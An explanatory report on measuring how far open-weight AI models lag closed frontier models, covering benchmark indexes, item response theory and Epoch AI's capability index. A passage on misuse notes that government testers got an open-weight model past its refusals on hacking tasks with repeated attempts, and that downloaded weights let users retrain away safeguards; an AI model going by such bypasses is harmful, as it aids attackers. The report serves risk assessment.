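# How many months open-weight and rival AI models trail the leading closed models

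## What it means for one model to be months behind another

When one AI developer releases a model with a new ability, others take weeks or months to release models with the same ability. This delay is the time lag. People most often quote the lag between closed models, which their developers keep on their own servers, and open-weight models, which anyone can download.

An open-weight model is one whose developer has published its weights, the very large set of numbers (also called parameters) that a model acquires in training and uses to turn an input into an output. Anyone with suitable hardware can download the model, run it and change it. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private and lets people use the model only through its own service. Open source is a stricter standard than open-weight, because it also requires the training code and information about the training data.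 Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) looked at sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the data recipe required by the standard definition of open source. Without that recipe, people can use and modify a model but cannot rebuild it from scratch.

Researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a fixed way of scoring the answers. Two benchmarks mentioned below are AIME, a mathematics exam for strong American high-school students, and GPQA Diamond, a set of doctorate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry. The frontier on a benchmark is the best score any released model has reached by a given date, and the closed frontier counts only closed models. The two frontiers have mostly been the same. According to Mozilla, the top four models on one widely used index on 1 September 2026 were closed, and the next four were open.

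A follower is any developer or model that reaches a level after the frontier did. Most followers discussed here are open-weight, but a closed model can be one too. For example, Qwen3-Max is available only through the service of its Chinese developer, Alibaba, and has trailed the American leaders.

### Why people measure the lag

A developer that has released a model's weights cannot take them back. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face can delete the model, which stops many casual users, but anyone who already has a copy can keep it and pass it on, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Users who hold the weights can also remove safeguards more easily, by retraining the model to undo its training to refuse harmful requests. Monitoring, filters and bans on abusive users no longer work once the weights are out, because they depend on control over access. In *How Far Behind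 the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) calls the resulting risk of misuse persistent and irreversible. When its testers gave hacking tasks to DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open-weight model, the model occasionally refused, but a few repeat attempts got past the refusals. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that whether a system can help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon depends on the safeguards its own developer builds in. A leading company's precautions therefore do not cover another company's model that matches its own some months later, and AISI treats the lag as time for defenders to prepare. The lag only approximates that time, because *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) distinguishes the lag between release dates from the time a particular attacker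 or defender needs to find an adequate substitute, and from the time before anyone puts an attack or a defence to use.

### Two distances on one plot

On a plot of score against date, the closed frontier looks like a staircase. It stays flat until a new closed model beats the previous best, and it steps up on that day. A follower is a dot below the staircase.

The time lag is the horizontal distance from that dot left to the staircase. The score gap is the vertical distance from the dot up to the staircase, which is the difference between the frontier's score and the follower's on the same date.

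The same thing in symbols: a follower with score S comes out on date D, and T is the earliest date on which any closed model had scored S or more. Then

time lag = D − T

and, if F(t) is the closed frontier on date t and S is the score of the best follower by then,

score gap = F(t) − S.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Sebastian Raschka, 2026) draws this plot using an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. On 3 December 2026, the leading closed model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 337, a gap of 31 points. An earlier Anthropic model, Claude Fable 5.1, had reached Kimi's level 93 days before, so the lag on that date was about three months.

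The score gap can change while the time lag stays the same. If the leader makes a large jump tomorrow, the score gap widens at once, but the lag of a follower that is already out does not change, because the date when a leading model first reached the follower's score is fixed. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026) gives an example from June 2026. The open-weight model GLM-5.2 scored 51 on another Artificial Analysis index, a level OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had reached 3.4 months earlier. But the best closed model by then, Claude Fable 5, scored 60. The 3.4-month lag is correct, but it does not measure that nine-point gap.

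Measuring the lag in months is useful mainly because points on different indexes can't be compared directly. Nobody can say whether 31 points on one index is more or less than nine on another, whereas a month is the same length on every test. But the lag depends on how fast the leaders are moving as well as on how good the follower is. If the frontier rises at a steady rate, the lag is roughly the score gap divided by that rate. A follower ten points behind is five months behind if the frontier gains two points a month, and two and a half months behind if it gains four. So the lag can shrink even when the score gap doesn't, and if the frontier is accelerating, a constant lag means a growing score gap.

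Every lag above is backward-looking, meaning it measures how long ago the frontier was at the level of today's best follower. For many purposes, the forward-looking lag would be more useful, which is how long followers will take to reach today's frontier. The plot cannot show this because no follower has reached that level yet.

### A worked case: o1-preview and DeepSeek-R1

On 12 September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, a closed model that works through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) gives its scores for a single attempt at each question. The model solved 44.6% of the problems on AIME, compared with 9.3% for GPT-4o, OpenAI's earlier model. It answered 73.3% of the questions on GPQA Diamond correctly, compared with 50.6% for GPT-4o.

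The follower was R1, a reasoning model whose weights the Chinese company DeepSeek (2025) released on 20 January 2025 under a licence that permits almost any use. R1 scored 79.8% on AIME and 71.5% on GPQA Diamond, according to its technical report, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025).

The lag between two models can be measured by when each passes a fixed score, such as 70% on GPQA Diamond. The closed frontier passed that score with o1-preview on 12 September, and R1 passed it 130 days (about 4.3 months) later, on 20 January. R1 also beat o1-preview's AIME score by 35 points. Raschka finds the same 130-day lag using a broad index instead of single tests.

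The measured lag depends on the score chosen as the threshold. If the threshold is raised from 70% to o1-preview's full 73.3%, R1 falls short at 71.5%. In January 2025, the lag at that level was still growing and could only be reported as more than 130 days.

### Which tests, which models, which dates

Anyone who estimates the lag has to settle three things before counting any days, and R1 shows how much hangs on each.

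The measured lag depends partly on the choice of test. On SimpleQA, a benchmark of short questions about obscure facts, R1 scored 30.1%, while the version of GPT-4o that OpenAI released on 13 May 2024 scored 38.2%. R1 therefore trailed a closed model more than eight months old on this test, in the same week that it matched OpenAI's newest reasoning model on AIME. The lag also depends on who runs the test, and how. On its page *o1-preview*, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI models, lists a score of 50% for that model on GPQA Diamond, more than 20 points below OpenAI's own figure. OpenAI ran its o1 tests with the maximum allowance of computation unless it noted otherwise, which may explain part of the difference. DeepSeek found OpenAI's full o1 model hard to access from mainland China, so it copied that model's scores from official reports. When the leader's score comes from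 one laboratory and the follower's from another, the lag may partly reflect differences in how they ran the tests.

The lag also depends on which models are chosen as leader and follower. DeepSeek announced R1 as being on par with the full o1, not the preview. OpenAI released the full o1 on 5 December 2024, according to Epoch AI, which puts R1 only 46 days behind. DeepSeek's comparison used the version dated 17 December, which reduces the lag to 34 days. The choice of follower can matter just as much. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, while Raschka put the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, at 177 days. On the same plot, the lag was therefore nearly twice as long for American open-weight models as for open-weight models in general.

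The measured lag depends on which dates are compared, because a model can have several. OpenAI published scores for the full o1, including 74.4% on AIME, on the same September day that it released the preview. R1 is 130 days behind the full o1 if the count starts when the scores were published, but 46 days behind if it starts at release. For o3, the next model in the series, Epoch AI records publication on 20 December 2024 and release on 16 April 2025, almost four months apart. Trailing models can also have more than one date, since a company may offer a model through its own service first and publish the weights later. In July 2026, AISI would not test Moonshot's Kimi K3 as an open-weight model until the weights were out, which Moonshot had announced for the end of that month.

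The lag can also depend on the day the count stops. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026 and 93 days behind on 3 December, only because another 29 days had passed without a better open-weight model. The lag at release measures how long one developer took to catch up, and the lag today tends to be longer because it also includes the wait for the next release.

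Any lag measured from public dates compares the models the public could use, and the gap between the laboratories themselves may be larger or smaller. Companies test models privately before releasing them, so both leaders and followers have unreleased models. Epoch AI notes that the leading closed laboratories do not always release their most capable ones.

### The spread of estimates

Depending on these choices, R1 was 34 days, 130 days or more than eight months behind. Estimates made in 2026 also vary widely, from about two months to about ten. Even a single organisation's figures differ. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists results of four months, six to seven months and about seven months, all published between May and October. Some of the spread must come from how people measure the lag. Some of it may be real, since a follower can be close behind in one skill and far behind in another,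 and the lag can change within a year. A reader told only that open-weight models are some number of months behind cannot tell which of these produced the number.

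## Finding the date when a closed model first reached the same score

The simplest way to estimate the lag requires only each model's score and release date. If an open-weight model scored S and its weights came out on date D, the lag is again D − T, where T is the release date of the earliest closed model that scored S or more.

For example, Amazon published the weights of Ergo on 1 December 2026, and Raschka gives the model a score of 323. The first closed model to score at least 323 was Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released on 9 June. Ergo therefore trailed it by 175 days, or a little under six months.

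The three estimates below all use scores from Artificial Analysis, which runs its own tests on models from many developers under the same conditions. This avoids one problem with comparing R1 and o1-preview, whose scores came from two different laboratories. Artificial Analysis publishes two broad scores. Its Intelligence Index is a weighted average of about ten hard benchmarks, and the firm adds and removes benchmarks as models improve. Its Progress Index v1, according to Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends*, uses item response theory, a statistical method that estimates the models' ability and the tests' difficulty together, which puts models from different years on one scale.

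### What the method finds

Raschka applied the method to the Progress Index in December 2026 and found that several major open-weight models were roughly two to six months behind when their weights came out. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind, DeepSeek-R1 130 days, Moonshot's Kimi K3 95 days and Ergo 175 days.

The top of that range depends on which releases count. Amazon's Ergo was the best American open-weight model when it came out, but Kimi K3.1 Pro scored higher and had already been available for four weeks. Ergo's 175-day lag therefore measures how far Amazon was behind, rather than how far the best open-weight model was. Without Ergo, the lags at release that Raschka gives in the text run from 64 days, for Kimi K3.1 Pro, to 130 days.

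*How far behind is open-source AI?* has a stricter rule for choosing followers, including a model only if it beat every earlier open-weight model on the Intelligence Index. Of the 324 open-weight models on the list on 17 June 2026, 23 met this rule. The newest, GLM-5.2, had a lag of 3.4 months. The shortest lag was 2.2 months, for DeepSeek V4 Pro, which matched Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. The longest was 9.8 months, for DeepSeek V3 in December 2024, which matched Claude 3 Opus. Conffab's *State of the AI Model Landscape* reports that a speaker from Artificial Analysis gave a similar range, roughly three to nine months since mid-2023. This is weak confirmation, since both ranges rely on the firm's own tests.

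Applied mechanically, the rule picks a small model called Solar Mini as the best open-weight model of early 2024, ahead of Mixtral 8×7B, Llama-2-70B and Qwen-72B. The page's author considers all three stronger and removed Solar Mini by hand, which seems reasonable. Solar Mini ranked first because the index uses the hard tests of 2026, and models from 2023 get so few of those questions right that a handful of answers can decide their order. The same noise must affect other old models whose positions happen to look plausible, so the lags from 2023 and early 2024 are the least reliable.

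### The launch date and the weights date

Moonshot offered Kimi K3.1 Pro through its API, which lets other people's software use the model, before it published the weights. Willison (2026) noted in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the model became available there on 23 October. Moonshot AI promised in its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* to release the full weights by 4 November, and TechNode reported on 5 November, in *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026), that they were on Hugging Face.

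On the Progress Index, the matching closed model is Claude Fable 5.1. Raschka's figure of 64 days before 4 November puts its release on 1 September. That fits with the announcement of 4 September in which Artificial Analysis (2026) already had Fable 5.1 at the top of its Intelligence Index. Counting from 1 September gives these lags:

| Counting up to | Date in 2026 | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Launch on Moonshot's API | 23 October | 52 days |
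| Release of the weights | 4 November | 64 days |
| Raschka's calculation | 3 December | 93 days |

All three counts are correct. The 52-day count is the best measure of how quickly Moonshot caught up, because the model was already working on 23 October. The 64-day count is better for assessing misuse, because Moonshot controlled access to the model until 4 November.

Moonshot also launched Kimi K3 before releasing its weights. The launch was on 16 July, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM* (2026), and *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (Willison, 2026) dates the release of the weights to 27 July. Using the launch date instead of the weights date reduces Raschka's 95 days to 84. A difference of 11 or 12 days matters little in a nine-month lag but is almost a fifth of a 64-day lag.

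A closed model can also be withdrawn after its release. Fable 5 came out on 9 June, and Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked it first on the index but noted that it was unavailable by 16 June. The method counts from the first release and ignores withdrawals, so Ergo's 175-day lag includes a period when customers could not use Fable 5.

### The same model on the other index

On the Intelligence Index, Kimi K3.1 Pro is matched with a different closed model, Claude Opus 5.5. When Kimi launched, Willison reported a score of 55 for it and 53 for Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon. Only Opus 5.5, with 58, had already reached Kimi's level. Opus 5.5 was not yet leading the index on 4 September, so it presumably came out after that date. That would make Kimi's lag at most 49 days measured to its API launch, or 61 days measured to the release of its weights.

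The two indexes disagree more about Kimi K3. In July, Artificial Analysis (2026) put it within three points of Fable 5, which had scored 60 in June. That gives Kimi K3 a score of about 57, just above the 56 of Claude Opus 4.8, the best closed model before Fable 5. Fable 5 was therefore the first closed model to reach Kimi K3's level, on 9 June, 48 days before the release of Kimi K3's weights on 27 July. That is about half of the 95 days that Raschka found on the Progress Index using the same method, testing firm and weights date.

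### What happens when the index changes

Artificial Analysis rebuilds the Intelligence Index because a benchmark can no longer distinguish between the leading models once they all get nearly everything right. The newsletter datamager points out that, as a result, the top score on the index fell from 69 in August 2025 to 61 a year later, although the models had improved a great deal in between.

Models have different strengths, so changing an index's tests or weights can change their order, and therefore the lag. Lowering every score by the same amount would change neither. As an example of new weights, suppose an index combines exam questions with agent tasks, in which a model uses tools over many steps. The old version gives exam questions 70% of the weight, and the new version gives them 50%.

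| Model | Release | Exam questions | Agent tasks | Old index | New index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed model X | January | 80 | 40 | 68 | 60 |
| Closed model Y | June | 70 | 60 | 67 | 65 |
| Open-weight model Z | August | 72 | 50 | 65.4 | 61 |

On the old index, X was the first closed model to reach Z's score, so Z is seven months behind. On the new index, X scores one point below Z, and the first closed model to reach Z's score was Y, so Z is two months behind. The models and their scores on the two kinds of task are the same in both cases.

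The change from version 4.0 to 4.1 in June 2026 was of this kind. Artificial Analysis replaced three tests with harder ones, dropped a fourth and raised the weight of agent tasks from 25% to 34%. Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) gives scores for five models from shortly before the change, and the June announcement of the new version gives scores for the same five.

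| Model | Type | Version 4.0, 30 April | Version 4.1, 16 June |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Closed | 60 | 55 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Closed | 57 | 46 |
| Kimi K2.6 | Open-weight | 54 | 43 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | Open-weight | 54 | 42 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Open-weight | 52 | 44 |

Every score fell, GPT-5.5's by 5 points and MiMo's by 12. The gap between GPT-5.5 and the best of these open-weight models grew from 6 points to 11, and DeepSeek V4 Pro went from last of the three open-weight models to first. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, both closed models, were tied at 57 in April, according to Open Source For You's *Kimi K2.6 Pushes Open-Weights AI To Within Three Points Of Frontier Models*. On version 4.1, Gemini has 46 and GPT-5.4 has at least 51.

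The shortest lag in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, 2.2 months for DeepSeek V4 Pro, depends on the version of the index. The series includes the model because it scored higher on version 4.1 than every earlier open-weight model. It would not have qualified on version 4.0, the version in use the month DeepSeek released it. Kimi K2.6 already led open-weight models on that version with a score of 54, as Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K2.6* (2026) reported on 20 April.

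The changes have since become more frequent. The version history in Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists eight versions between June and November 2026, including minor ones. By version 5.0.1, every test in version 4.1 had been changed or removed. Anyone who copies scores from news reports can easily mix versions without noticing. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55 in October, and its lag on the version then in use was at most 49 days. Matching it to GPT-5.5, which scored 55 in June on an earlier version, would make the lag seem nearly six months, because GPT-5.5 was out by 30 April.

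Taking every score from one version, as *How far behind is open-source AI?* does, avoids this. But someone then has to run the new tests on the old models, which takes time. For a gallery of model designs, Raschka (2026) collected Intelligence Index scores on 2 November, soon after version 5.0 appeared. Of the 87 models in the gallery that had a page at Artificial Analysis, only 15 had a score on the new version. Similar gaps among closed models would make the measured lag too short, because if the first closed model to reach the score had no result on the new version, the search would skip it and stop at a later one.

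Even regrading the same answers can change a score. In August, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced the AI models that grade some of its tests. Most scores changed by less than a point, but Muse Spark 1.2 gained 2.7 points. A change that large can change the measured lag when several closed models score within a point or two of one another, as they did in June and October.

### One headline score or eighteen measures

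In June 2026 Jamie Dborin, a founder of the AI services company Doubleword, applied the same idea to many scores. In *Prediction*, Dborin (2026) began with the Intelligence Index and found that the lag had been shrinking steadily since about the summer of 2024. A straight line through it would reach zero in December 2026. Dborin then repeated the calculation for 18 measures published by Artificial Analysis and averaged the lags for each month. The line through those averages was almost flat, at just under five months for the whole period.

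Most of the improvement was in coding. On the coding index, open-weight models went from 15 months behind to one or two. On most other measures, the lag grew moderately.

These statements are arithmetically consistent. A fall of 13 or 14 months in one of 18 measures lowers the average by about three-quarters of a month. For the average to stay flat, the other 17 lags must have grown by a moderate amount, about 0.8 months on average. A company that sells AI services has an interest in which models customers think are good enough, but the flat average does little to promote open-weight models. Dborin presents the more dramatic result mainly to cast doubt on it.

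The average of the 18 measures probably counts some tests more than once, because the measures include the Intelligence Index and the coding index, which are both composites. Leaving out the Intelligence Index would strengthen Dborin's point. Its lag was shrinking, so the average lag of the remaining measures would slope slightly upwards.

The headline lag can shrink while the average lag does not, as the invented models above illustrate. X was the first closed model to reach Z's score of 72 on exam questions, seven months before Z. Y was the first to reach Z's score of 50 on agent tasks, two months before Z. These two lags average four and a half months regardless of the index's weights, but the lag on the combined index is seven months with one set of weights and two with the other. Unlike an average of separate lags, a combined score lets a follower offset weakness in one skill with strength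 in another. Coding also counts for much more in the headline score. It made up about a quarter of the Intelligence Index in the first half of 2026, while the coding index is one of 18 equal entries in Dborin's average.

So the shrinking lag and the flat one describe different things. The headline figure is more useful to someone who wants a general-purpose model and accepts the index's weighting. Someone who cares about one skill would learn little from either number and more from the lag for that skill.

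Dborin's five months are also not directly comparable with the lags at release, because a monthly reading includes the time since the last good open-weight model came out, as Raschka's 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro do. The 23 record-setting releases in *How far behind is open-source AI?* give a rough estimate of this effect. If they were spread evenly over about three and a half years, they would come a little less than two months apart. The latest release would then be almost a month old on average, so a monthly series would show lags almost a month longer than a series taken on release days. The difference is larger if the releases bunch together.

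### How much one crossing decides

The method counts days exactly, but luck can decide which closed model it counts from. The lag depends on the first closed model to reach S, and a small change in any score can make that a different model, while some larger changes have no effect. Kimi K3 scored about 57 on the Intelligence Index in July, one point above Opus 4.8. Its match was Fable 5, which gave a lag of 48 days. If it had scored one point lower, its match would have been Opus 4.8 or an older model, and the lag would have been longer. A score of 58, 59 or 60 would have left the match and the lag unchanged.

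A model that takes the same test twice will not get exactly the same score, and none of the three estimates gives a margin of error for its lags. These measurement errors may not cancel out, because the method favours lucky scores among both closed and open-weight models. It sets T by the earliest closed model to reach S, and the more closed models there are just below S, the more likely it is that one of them got there by luck. That makes T too early and the lag too long. A rule that admits only record-setting open-weight models favours those whose scores came out a little high, which makes the lag too short. The published lags don't show which effect is larger.

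Averaging over many releases would reduce the influence of any one crossing, but only 23 record-setting releases cover the whole period since 2023. The earliest of them have the least reliable scores.

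## Combining many benchmarks into one capability score

When Artificial Analysis adds benchmarks to its Intelligence Index, it has to run them on old models or leave those models out. Its Progress Index avoids this problem by using item response theory, a method from educational testing that can put two models on one scale even if they were never run on the same benchmark. Epoch AI uses the same method to combine many benchmarks into a single capability score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Each ECI score has a margin of error, and the size of the lag depends heavily on how one treats that margin.

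### Ability and difficulty on one scale

Suppose one class sits an easy exam and another class sits a hard one. A student with 70% on the hard exam may be better than a student with 90% on the easy one, and the marks alone cannot settle it. Item response theory gives every student a number for ability and every question a number for difficulty, both on the same scale. In its simplest form, the chance that a student answers a question correctly depends only on the difference between these two numbers:

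chance of success = σ(ability − difficulty), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The function σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. A student whose ability equals the question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. The chance is 73% if the student's ability is one unit above the difficulty, 88% if it is two units above and 27% if it is one unit below. Statisticians call this the one-parameter model because it describes each question by a single number.

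The same formula works for AI models and whole benchmarks if we replace the chance of success with the share of questions a model gets right. In this invented example, only model B takes both tests.

| Model | Easy test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | not taken |
| B | 88% | 27% |
| C | not taken | 73% |

If the easy test has a difficulty of 0, model A's score of 50% on it gives A an ability of 0 as well. B scored 88% on the same test, which gives B an ability of 2. B scored 27% on the hard test, so that test's difficulty is one unit above B's ability, at 3. C scored 73% on the hard test, so C's ability is one unit above that test's difficulty, at 4. C's ability is therefore four units higher than A's, although the two models took no test in common.

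The whole comparison depends on B. If B is bad at the subject of the hard test, that test will look harder than it is, and the estimate of C's ability will be too high. When many models link each pair of tests, such quirks partly cancel out.

### The formula behind the ECI

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method that the ECI uses. Their formula adds a second number for each benchmark, its slope:

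expected score = σ(α × (C − D))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the slope. The slope is steep when a benchmark's questions are about equally hard, because a small gain in capability then takes a model from failing most of them to passing most of them. If the questions range from easy to very hard, the score rises slowly.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes. The slope is 0.08 for WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, and 0.21 for ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles.

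| Model's ECI | Expected score on WeirdML | Expected score on ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

A model needs about 35 more ECI points to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, but only about 13 on ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI is therefore better at separating models with ECI scores near 145. But it hardly distinguishes models far from that level, because they all score near 0% or 100%.

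A program estimates the capabilities, difficulties and slopes by searching for the values that bring the predicted scores as close as possible to the actual ones. Ho and colleagues ran it on 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, leaving out any model with results on three benchmarks or fewer. The calculation does not use release dates or computing power, so the steady rise of the frontier in the results comes from the scores, not from an assumption that newer models are better.

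The formula does not determine the scale's zero point or unit size. Adding 10 to every capability and difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged, as does doubling them all while halving the slopes. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so every other score is relative to those two models.

Some of Epoch AI's published scores show how the chain of tests works. Llama 2-7B, a small model from 2023, scored 17% on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems. GPT-4 scored 92% on GSM8K and 1% on a mock version of AIME. GPT-5 scored 87% on the mock AIME and 25% on FrontierMath, which goes up to research-level mathematics. GPT-4's scores connect GSM8K to the mock AIME, so Llama 2-7B and GPT-5 can be on the same scale without sharing a test.

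GPT-4 alone would be a weak link between the two tests. Its score of 1% shows that the mock AIME is well above its level, but gives little idea of how far above. Models with middling scores on both tests are much more useful. Few models yet do well on the newest benchmarks, so Ho and colleagues suspect that their difficulty estimates for those benchmarks are somewhat too high. Epoch AI now includes a model only if it has at least four scores between 10% and 90%.

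### One number for many skills

In an ordinary index, someone has to decide how much each test counts, but in the ECI the weights come from the fit. According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, benchmarks that carry more information count for more, and a model that excels in one narrow field may still get a low ECI.

The formula assumes that a single number can describe a model. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that this is false, but they kept the assumption for simplicity and checked how badly it failed. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the single number explained about 81% of the variation between models on average. Models from the same developer tended to deviate from the predictions in similar ways. Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark. Several did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images, while Google's Gemini models did better.

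The single score hides such differences between fields. According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, there are also separate ECI scores for software engineering and mathematics.

The choice of tests still matters when an index uses item response theory. Raschka's 130-day lag for DeepSeek-R1 came from the Progress Index, which uses the same kind of statistics as Epoch AI's index. In Epoch AI's table, R1 scores 139.9, above o1-preview's 136.0 and below the full o1's 142.8. The first closed model to score at least as high as R1 is therefore the full o1, in the version of 17 December 2024, which makes the lag 34 days.

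### The estimate for January to May 2026

In May 2026 Epoch AI used the ECI to estimate how far open-weight models had trailed since the start of the year. It repeated the same steps for each of the 148 days from 1 January to 28 May:

1. Take the open-weight model with the highest ECI among those already released.
2. Look back through the models that held the highest ECI of all when they were the newest leaders.
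3. Find the latest date on which the leading model was not significantly better than the open-weight model.
4. Count the days since that date.

The lag is the average of the 148 counts.

To decide what "significantly better" means, Epoch AI used the bootstrap, a standard way to estimate uncertainty from the data alone. It draws scores at random from the benchmark results, putting each one back before drawing the next, so the new set contains some results two or three times and others not at all. Refitting the index to this set gives slightly different ECI scores, and repeating this many times gives many versions of each model's score. If the open-weight model beats the former leader in at least 5% of these versions, Epoch AI treats it as having plausibly caught up.

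The comparison always uses two scores from the same version, which matters because the top models' scores seem to rise and fall together. The published range is 148.4 to 159.3 for Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from Moonshot, and 150.8 to 161.4 for Gemini 3 Pro. These ranges mostly overlap, but Kimi K2.6 could still be behind in nearly every version if the two scores move together.

With this rule, the average lag was four months. It would be six months if the open-weight model needed a strictly higher ECI than the former leader. The average score gap was 8 points (90% interval 7 to 11), about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

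### Kimi K2.6 as an example

Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 on 20 April 2026, and Epoch AI gave it an ECI of 151.6. These are the closed models that matter for its lag:

| Closed model | Release | ECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 150.0 |
| GPT-5 Pro | 7 October 2025 | 150.2 |
| GPT-5.1 | 13 November 2025 | 149.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | 153.5 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 11 December 2025 | 154.2 |
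| GPT-5.3 Codex | 5 February 2026 | 155.9 |

Kimi K2.6 scores above GPT-5 and the next leading closed model, GPT-5 Pro, but below the one after that, Gemini 3 Pro. Gemini 3 Pro was therefore the first closed model to reach Kimi K2.6's level, and it came out 153 days, or 5.0 months, before Kimi K2.6. This is the same time lag, D − T, as in the earlier sections.

One could also count the lag from the release of a model that Kimi K2.6 beats, which gives 6.4 months from GPT-5 Pro and 8.4 months from GPT-5. The 8.4 months is how long it took for any open-weight model in the table to beat GPT-5. That figure is more useful to a developer asking how long its new model will stay ahead, while the 5.0-month figure is more useful to a user asking how dated Kimi K2.6 is.

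The 5% rule can shorten the 5.0-month lag. If Kimi K2.6 beats Gemini 3 Pro in at least 5% of the bootstrap versions, the count starts on 11 December, when GPT-5.2 Pro took the lead, and the lag is 4.3 months. If Kimi K2.6 also beats GPT-5.2 Pro that often, the count starts on 5 February and the lag is 2.4 months. The published ranges alone are not enough to determine which of these applies.

Kimi K2.6 led open-weight models only in the last part of the period. Applying the strict rule to the scores in Epoch AI's table gives the following lags for the whole period.

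| Dates in 2026 | Best open-weight model | ECI | First closed model at that level | Lag, first to last day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–26 January | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 146.5 | o3, 16 April 2025 | 8.5 to 9.4 months |
| 27 January–19 April | Kimi K2.5 | 148.2 | GPT-5, 7 August 2025 | 5.7 to 8.4 months |
| 20 April–28 May | Kimi K2.6 | 151.6 | Gemini 3 Pro, 18 November 2025 | 5.0 to 6.3 months |

The average over all 148 days is about seven months, compared with the six Epoch AI reports. The same scores give an average gap of 8.2 points, which agrees with Epoch AI's figure of 8. The extra month may come from small differences between the scores in the table and those used in the analysis, or from a detail of the strict rule. Either way, the strict lag is well above four months.

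Later refits can also change the lag, because every new result goes into one joint calculation. In a later set of scores from Epoch AI, Kimi K2.6 has 151.0 and Gemini 3 Pro has 153.1, which leaves Kimi K2.6's lag unchanged. But the lag did change for GLM-5.1, which the Chinese company Z.ai released on 7 April 2026. In May its score was 149.94, just below GPT-5, which put it 8.0 months behind. In the later set it has 150.85, above GPT-5 Pro, and its lag falls to 4.6 months, though its score rose by less than one point.

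### Why the 5% rule shortens the lag

The 5% rule can only shorten the lag. It lets a follower match leaders that scored higher than it did, without removing any matches with leaders that scored lower. Each extra match moves the start of the count to a later date. Noisier scores let a follower match more leaders, which shortens the lag further.

Alibaba's Qwen3-Max is an extreme case. In the later scores from Epoch AI, its ECI is 143.8, with a 90% range from 140.5 to 157.8. It came out on 24 September 2025, when GPT-5 led with 150. By its best estimate, Qwen3-Max was 5.8 months behind, because Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed 143.8 on 31 March. But the range implies a 5% chance that its true score is above 157.8, and so at least a 5% chance that it is above 150. Under the 5% rule, Qwen3-Max would have had no lag on the day it came out, mainly because its score is so uncertain.

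The 5% rule still suits readers who want to be confident that the leader really is ahead, because it requires strong evidence before counting any lag and so gives a cautious minimum. The best estimates are better for finding the most likely lag, because a follower's true score is roughly as likely to be below its estimate as above it. By that standard, six months is the better guide to how far open-weight models trailed in early 2026, and four months is closer to a lower limit.

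The score gap supports this reading. Epoch AI finds that the frontier has gained about 14 ECI points a year since September 2024. At that rate, 8 points is almost seven months of progress, and the interval of 7 to 11 points is six to a little over nine months. The 8-point figure is the difference between two best estimates, with no allowance for uncertainty in the follower's favor. So the headline figures of four months and 8 points are not the same gap expressed in different units.

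### What a gap of 8 points amounts to

How much an 8-point gap between two models separates their scores on a single benchmark depends on the benchmark's slope. If one model is 4 points above a benchmark's difficulty and the other is 4 points below, the formula predicts scores of about 70% and 30% with ARC-AGI's slope, and about 58% and 42% with WeirdML's.

The gap can also be read as a difference in task length. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures how long tasks take humans and finds the longest tasks a model can complete at a given success rate. Epoch AI notes that when it launched the ECI, 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of this length. If that still held in 2026, a model 8 points ahead could handle tasks about three times as long.

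*General capability* disputes that ECI points are equal steps. It argues that the size of the intervals comes from modelling assumptions, as it does with IQ, where going from 115 to 130 is not really the same gain as going from 85 to 100. The objection is reasonable, but it applies much more to the 8 points than to the lag in months. The lag depends only on the models' ranking and dates, which stay the same if parts of the scale are stretched or squeezed.

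### The estimate of October 2025

Epoch AI published an earlier estimate in October 2025, covering January 2023 to October 2025. The headline figure was a lag of three months, and the more exact result was 3.5 months, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.3. The average score gap was 7 points, with an interval of 0 to 14.

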